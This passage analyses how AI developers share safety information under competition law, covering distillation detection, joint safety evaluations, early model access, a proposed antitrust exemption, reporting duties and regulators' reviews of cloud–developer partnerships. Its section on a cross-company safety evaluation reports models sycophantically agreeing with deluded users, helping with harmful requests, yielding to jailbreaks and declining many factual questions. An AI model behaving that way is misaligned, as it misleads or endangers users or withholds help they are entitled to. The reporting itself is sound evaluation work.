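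Sharing helps because a careful copier of AI models spreads its requests over many accounts and several developers, so each company sees only a small, ordinary-looking part. Developers could compare account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and the same text always gives the same code. Two companies can therefore discover that they received an identical prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. A copier can defeat the simplest version of this check by changing one word, because the altered prompt gives a different hash.

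Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, has testified that distillation helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said that, because of competition law, members had only cautiously discussed how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony in support of a legal exemption that its authors helped to develop. The developers have a commercial interest in countering distillation as well as a safety one, since a copied model takes customers from all of them. This makes distillation an easy subject for cooperation, so cooperation on it would be weak evidence that they would cooperate on a danger that threatened only the public.

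### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They used the ordinary APIs but relaxed some external filters that would have blocked test questions and hidden how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings in August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

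OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and got more wrong.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated conversations and tasks. It found that o3 generally behaved at least as well as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. All the models from both companies except o3 sometimes agreed sycophantically with users who were wrong or deluded.

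The two companies published unflattering results about themselves, which makes the exercise more credible than an ordinary product comparison. But each designed its tests around its own models, so the scores are not a fair ranking of the companies. The timing also limited the benefit, because customers were already using all the models and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the findings appeared.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a commercial dispute just before publication, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

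### Early access to restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations, including rivals, a preview of its Mythos model before general release so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and at the US government's request it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners.

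*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) presents these programmes as a way to let defenders use new hacking abilities before attackers do. Anthropic also has a more direct interest, because its weights sit in data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, and the flaws that Mythos finds in their software could include ones that expose Claude. The cloud providers also have an interest in protecting one of their largest customers.

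One drawback is that rivals can study the model early. They do not get the weights, but they can see which tasks it handles well and start preparing a response. Restricted access also leaves the developer to decide who counts as trusted, and a small software company may wait longer for protection than a large competitor.

According to Just Security, restricting access to a model is also meant to delay distillation. The delay is easily lost if another developer sells a comparable model to everyone, because copiers need access to only one of them. Anthropic could limit Mythos without an agreement with OpenAI, but preserving the delay would require several developers to restrict their models together, and competition law is a serious obstacle to that.

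### What competition law allows

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Lawyers call these per se violations. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether they do more harm than good to competition.

| What rivals share or agree | Usual risk |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or signs of an attack | Low, if they share only what the recipient needs |
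| Safety research or a common test | Usually low |
| Release dates or training plans | Higher, because rivals could use them to time their own launches |
| Prices, costs or customers' terms | High |
| A joint refusal to serve a suspected copier | High, because it may count as a boycott |
| A joint delay of new models | Very high, because it limits what customers can buy |

An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if they made it for safety reasons. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade its engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence, holding that under the rule of reason courts consider an agreement's effects on competition and cannot accept the argument that competition itself is unsafe. A court could reject a similar defence from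 two developers that agreed to hold back a model.

Companies now have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on the subject. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, including how it should treat information sharing. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but that often takes months, and companies may need an answer about a newly discovered jailbreak the same week.

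The agencies dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. They announced in April 2014 that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous because such a statement does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. In December 2015, Congress passed an act that exempted this kind of sharing from competition law. ArcaMax reports that a long-term renewal of the act has since stalled. The act covers ordinary cyber threats, but not dangers such as a model that helps to design a biological weapon.

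Private lawsuits are a risk. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A complaint doesn't prove what the companies did, but it gives their lawyers a reason to be careful.

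### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would protect firms that exchange information and help each other against six kinds of risk, including theft by China and other named countries, weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It would also protect agreements between firms to delay or limit a model because of such a risk, if the firms first told the Justice Department the risk and the extent of the restriction.

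To qualify for the protection, a firm would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. A recipient would also need internal controls on other uses of the information. A cloud provider with its own models would need an information barrier between its security staff and the team that competes with the sender. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

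The bill states that its protection for information sharing does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of cost information. It makes no such statement about joint delays, probably because a delay is itself a limit on supply. It would also keep notices of delays secret from the public, so customers might not learn why a model was late.

Supporters have tried the faster route of adding an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow one. Neither an exemption nor new guidance on AI safety appears to have been adopted by the end of November.

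Critics have mainly opposed joint delays. Companies approached Congress and regulators about an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and permission to agree limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. The EU's top competition enforcer has argued that competition reduces AI's risks (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

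Others think the companies need less help than they claim. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing law already offers several routes for joint safety work (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the unnamed competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

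These objections are strong against a joint slowdown, which would spare every participant the cost of competing, but much weaker against telling a rival about a jailbreak. A law or policy statement that covered only warnings and technical help would remove most of the legal doubt about ordinary safety sharing without settling the argument about delays.

### Duties to report

State laws now replace part of this voluntary system for the most serious events. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours, starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

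A report to a state government does not reach competitors unless officials pass it on. The duty to report also begins only after a sufficiently serious incident. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak before anyone has used it may not have to report it to the state, and its rivals will hear of it only if the developer chooses to tell them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs should be shared through voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. Its members have an interest in this view because wider reporting duties would fall on them.

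### Whether commercial ties help

A supplier that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to warn it about security flaws. Suppose Amazon finds a flaw that would cost Anthropic $100 million if attackers found it first. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing, so with that stake it would bear about $14.6 million of the loss, and it would also lose fees from reselling Claude. If warning Anthropic costs Amazon $5 million, Amazon is better off giving the warning. A rival with no stake would bear none of the loss and might win some of Anthropic's customers.

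Commercial ties also create channels for sharing safety information. Microsoft and OpenAI could set up a joint board because they already shared models and engineers, and cloud providers are natural partners for security work because they run the machines. But companies can cooperate without commercial ties, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models. Nor do such ties guarantee that a company will take part in shared safety work. SpaceX rents Anthropic a great deal of computing capacity but remains outside the forum.

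Evidence that these ties can hinder the sharing of safety information comes mainly from Microsoft and OpenAI, the closest of these partnerships. Microsoft reportedly ran the Indian test against OpenAI's advice while preparing to put GPT-4 into Bing. Two years later, OpenAI declined to explain to Microsoft how it had trained o1 to reason. That dispute was about commercial secrets, but a partner that does not know how a model was trained is less able to judge its dangers.

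Just Security considers fear of competition law a central reason developers do not cooperate more, while accepting that rivalry plays a part. Its evidence includes off-the-record remarks by developers' employees about their lawyers' advice. The lawyers' caution may be sincere, but it also suits a company that would rather keep its findings to itself, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. There is no well-documented case of a developer or supplier hiding a specific danger from a partner to compete with that partner, but such a case would be hard to discover because the partner would not know what it had missed.

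## What competition authorities have examined and decided

Competition authorities can stop a merger before it does harm, but merger law applies only when one company gains enough control or influence over another. Partnerships between AI developers and their suppliers often fall below that threshold. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and most of Microsoft's power over OpenAI has come from contracts. If a partnership doesn't count as a merger, an authority has to rely on its rules about companies' conduct, which usually take longer to apply.

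### What counts as a merger

- In the UK, a company must gain at least "material influence" over another's policy. Higher levels are de facto control, meaning the ability to decide that policy, and legal control. Moving up a level also counts, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. The target must also have large enough UK sales, or the two firms must together supply at least 25% of some product or service there.
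- In Germany, a "material competitive influence" is enough. For deals that qualify because of their high value, the target must also have substantial activities in the country.
- The EU requires "a change of control on a lasting basis", as a European Commission spokesperson told Fortune (2024).
- In the US, the Clayton Act prohibits buying shares or assets if this may substantially lessen competition. The buyer need not gain control, but the Act exempts purchases made solely for investment. Companies also don't have to notify the authorities before they buy non-voting shares.

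European authorities have applied their tests to five partnerships. They blocked none of them, and examined the effect on competition in only one.

| Partnership | Authority | Finding on influence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, 2023 | Influence since 2019, or 2021 at the latest | No review: OpenAI did too little in Germany at the time |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | EU, 2024 | No lasting control | No merger review |
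| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not control | No power to review |
| Microsoft and Mistral | UK, 2024 | No material influence | No power to review |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, 2024 | A merger | Cleared |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany, 2024 | A de facto takeover | No review: below the national thresholds |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, 2024 | Undecided | No review: Anthropic was too small in the UK |
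| Google and Anthropic | UK, 2024 | No material influence | No power to review |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI before OpenAI's German activities became substantial in 2023. Microsoft made another large investment that year, but the authority concluded that this had not deepened the existing link. It said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

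The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI, because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK at the time. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about the new $10 billion agreement. The CMA again took no action, because Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreement did not change that. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that by then it was too late to review the 2019 deal.

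The CMA opened a case in December 2023 because Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive suggested that its influence might have become control. After 15 months, the CMA decided that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events. OpenAI's board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's own executives and staff had also pressed for his return. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but the CMA did not consider Microsoft's role decisive. Satya Nadella later testified that he had vetoed some of the proposed directors, so Microsoft may have had more say than the CMA's wording implies, although influence over the choice of one board does not amount to lasting control.

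The evidence on computing and technology was stronger. Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some firms on other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently used OpenAI's ordinary API instead. The CMA redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft blocked the collaboration. Microsoft did accept a deal between OpenAI and Apple.

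OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it, but in September 2024 it listed five critical inputs through which Microsoft could pressure it. By October, the two companies were working on new computing terms, which gave OpenAI a reason to stress Microsoft's power.

In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but could not decide its policy. OpenAI had found new investors, begun buying computing from other providers and pursued business that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

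Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's shares seven months later. Under UK merger law, a holding of that size can be enough for material influence, but Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI, so the CMA could review the change only if it gave Microsoft control.

### Anthropic, Mistral and Inflection

The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK sales were below the threshold, which was then £70 million, and the CMA found no product of which the two companies together supplied 25% (CMA, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was $17 billion, so it would easily pass a sales test today if even 1% of that came from the UK.

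In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that the partnership did not give Google material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director. It could consult Anthropic's managers on important business, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. The CMA found no sign in the companies' internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google.

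The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon, although the first version of the agreement dated from October 2022. Authorities can easily miss influence that depends on private contracts.

A supply contract alone can give a company material influence over an AI developer if it makes the developer dependent on that company. The law firm Weil cites the CMA's decision on Microsoft and Mistral for this principle, although the CMA found no such dependence in that case.

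In 2024, the core team of the AI developer Inflection moved to Microsoft, which also gained rights to Inflection's technology. The CMA treated this as a merger because the team brought its expertise with it, according to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*, but found no competition problem because Inflection did little business in the UK. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) called it a de facto takeover. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded Inflection, now runs Microsoft AI. The Inflection deal was the only one that an authority fully reviewed, and it helped Microsoft build its own models.

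### Shared directors and observers

The Clayton Act also bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competing companies. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until 2023, when the two companies had only begun to compete for customers.

An observer attends board meetings but cannot vote, and the Act does not clearly cover observers. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement did not include that right. Microsoft gained the right to an observer in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, but it continued to receive information from OpenAI. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* traces the authorities' concern to the observer seat. In its own account, the CMA gives more weight to Altman's return.

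### Google's stake in Anthropic

The US Justice Department came closer than any European authority to breaking up one of these partnerships. In its case over Google's dominance of internet search, it proposed in November 2024 that Google be required to sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the idea in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended effects on a changing market, and proposed instead that Google give advance notice of future AI investments.

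### Investigations of conduct in the EU

After dropping its merger review, the European Commission asked Microsoft and OpenAI whether "certain exclusivity clauses" in their agreement could harm competitors, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said "the story is not over", The Decoder reported. No formal case on the clauses appears to have followed, and the companies have since ended the main exclusive terms themselves.

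On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This law imposes duties on large platforms without requiring proof that they have harmed anyone, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide sales. The two services had not been designated earlier because the usual thresholds depend partly on user numbers, which are hard to count when most customers are businesses with their own contracts. The Commission therefore spent a year examining the providers' market position.

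In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave the two companies' clouds, and that large investments in AI reinforce this. The companies have until June 2027 to comply with the Act. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, identifies two duties that fit cloud services: gatekeepers must not make it harder for users to switch between software services on their platforms, and must let users move their data out continuously and in real time.

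The DMA also forbids gatekeepers from competing with business customers by using the non-public data those customers generate on the platform. If this rule applies to model marketplaces, Amazon could not use Claude's Bedrock sales figures to plan its Nova models. FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider had used marketplace data in its business decisions.

Kirkwood notes that lawmakers wrote few of the DMA's other duties with cloud services in mind. A separate investigation into how well the law suits cloud services is still open. The designation does not cover Google Cloud, which has about 14% of the world market, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure. But Google's Gemini is a closer rival to Claude than Amazon's Nova is.

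### Investigations of conduct in the UK

The CMA has concentrated on Microsoft's software. Its 2025 cloud inquiry indicated that Microsoft's licences may make its software cost more on competing clouds than on Azure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority announced strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

Microsoft can raise rivals' costs by charging more for its software on other clouds than on Azure. Suppose a job needs $70 of computing on any cloud, and Microsoft charges $30 for the software on Azure and $60 elsewhere. A competing cloud would have to sell its computing for $40 to match Azure's total price of $100. If the computing costs $50 to provide, the competitor would lose $10 on the job. A business that stays on Azure for this reason is also more likely to buy its AI models there.

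In March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software, to begin in May. It covers products including Windows, Office and Copilot, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. The CMA chose not to prioritise similar investigations of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the decision a surprise and expects questions about whether the CMA is using its new powers enough.

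In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules specific to the company. The CMA's concerns include bundled software, high switching costs and cloud licences, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026). The consultation has closed, and the final decision is due by February 2027.

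In March, Amazon and Microsoft also announced changes to give UK cloud customers more choice. The CMA (2026) reported in October that the companies could do more. In November it began collecting evidence on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, and on the systems that control who may use a cloud account. Programs that rely on one provider's version of such tools can be hard to move to another provider.

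### US inquiries and private claims

US authorities have published much less. News organisations reported in 2024 that the FTC would examine Microsoft and OpenAI, while the Justice Department would examine Nvidia. The FTC then began a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought other companies' chips. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a lawsuit by early December 2026. The agencies often close investigations without announcing it, so it is hard to tell whether these are still active.

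Pressure for action in the US continues. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey in which technology managers said they stay on Azure mainly to avoid extra fees and called on regulators to step in. These managers would benefit from cheaper licences, so the survey is better evidence of dissatisfaction than of illegal conduct.

In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California, alleging that it had kept ChatGPT's prices high by being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing. To win, they would have to show that OpenAI could have bought enough computing elsewhere and would have passed on the savings. Neither this case nor the September 2026 lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown appears to have reached trial.

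### Testing the remedies

Under the earlier condition, a cloud provider gains by refusing to supply a developer if enough of the developer's customers move to the provider's in-house model. The table applies several remedies to one invented case. The provider earns 40 on the computing behind each unit the developer sells and 150 on each unit of sales that moves to its in-house model. It owns 13.4% of the developer, the same share that Google owns of Anthropic, and the developer earns 60 per unit. Without a remedy, the developer has no other source of computing, and 40% of its lost sales move to the in-house model.

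| Remedy | Gain from refusing | Loss from refusing | Refusal pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | Yes |
| An end to exclusivity lets half the sales run on other clouds | 30 | 44 | No |
| Easier data transfer lets a tenth of the sales run on other clouds | 54 | 47 | Yes |
| The cloud and model businesses become separate companies | 0 | 48 | No |
| The provider sells its stake in the developer | 60 | 40 | Yes |
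| An information barrier reduces the share of lost sales that the in-house model wins to 30% | 45 | 48 | No |

Limits on exclusivity work well in this example, but only if the developer can get computing power elsewhere. A large minimum purchase can tie a developer to a provider almost as firmly as an exclusive contract. The contracts the CMA examined between Anthropic and its cloud providers were not exclusive, but Anthropic has since promised all three clouds very large minimum payments. An authority could limit such commitments too, but providers might then build fewer data centres.

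The data-transfer duty in the Digital Markets Act addresses one of the smaller costs of switching cloud providers, so it does little for a developer with a large unused spending commitment. Ordinary businesses will probably benefit more because their commitments are smaller.

Separating the cloud business from the model business eliminates the cloud provider's reason to refuse to supply rival model developers. But the new model company would have to buy computing at a mark-up, and if it failed, customers would have one fewer model to choose from.

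A cloud provider that sells its stake in a developer no longer shares the developer's losses, so the sale has the opposite effect from the one intended. The Justice Department's original proposal that Google sell its stake in Anthropic might therefore have given Google slightly more reason to treat Anthropic badly. It would also have removed Google's already weak reason to favour Anthropic over other developers.

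An information barrier makes it harder for the in-house team to learn from the developer, but it works slowly. It would do little at Microsoft, because the company's licence already covers OpenAI's models.

A duty to treat all customers alike would directly forbid refusals to supply and unequal prices. But few customers buy on the same scale as OpenAI or Anthropic, so an authority would struggle to find a fair comparison. Microsoft also gives new chips to its own applications before it offers them to Azure customers, and a duty that covered only outside customers would not change that. If one provider gained a monopoly, equal treatment could help it keep prices high, as Hart and Tirole's model shows.

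### Whether authorities should have acted sooner

The main argument for earlier intervention is that competition may be hard to restore later. Microsoft gained its influence when OpenAI was too small for a review, and by the time OpenAI had become important, that influence was no longer new enough to review under merger law. Until April 2026, a business that wanted OpenAI's API through a large public cloud generally had to use Azure. Many companies chose their first AI suppliers in those years, and some will have built systems that are expensive to move. The CMA had evidence that the arrangement restricted OpenAI but no power under merger law to act on it. Digital rights campaigners criticised its decision to drop the investigation, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

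The companies reply that the partnerships created competition. Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that investing in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI". Later events support this. OpenAI and Anthropic have become strong rivals to their backers, and Microsoft gave up its main exclusive rights through negotiation. If authorities had blocked the early investments, the two developers might have grown more slowly or sold themselves to a larger company.

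This is a good reason not to block the investments, but it does not show that exclusivity was necessary. Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 under contracts that the CMA describes as non-exclusive. Microsoft took a greater risk in 2019, when OpenAI had no product, and may have needed more in return. That would be a better reason for exclusive terms in the first few years than for keeping some of them until 2026.

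No public evidence shows that regulators caused Microsoft to stop being OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier, and the CMA attributes the change to OpenAI's demand for computing. The timing still makes some influence plausible. On 13 January 2025, eight days before announcing the change publicly, Microsoft told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI’s exclusive compute supplier in practice", and the CMA relied on the new terms when it closed the case.

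OpenAI may also have used the threat of regulation in later talks with Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Microsoft's last exclusive sales rights ended in April 2026, more than a year after the UK case closed, but OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon is enough to explain that change without regulatory pressure.
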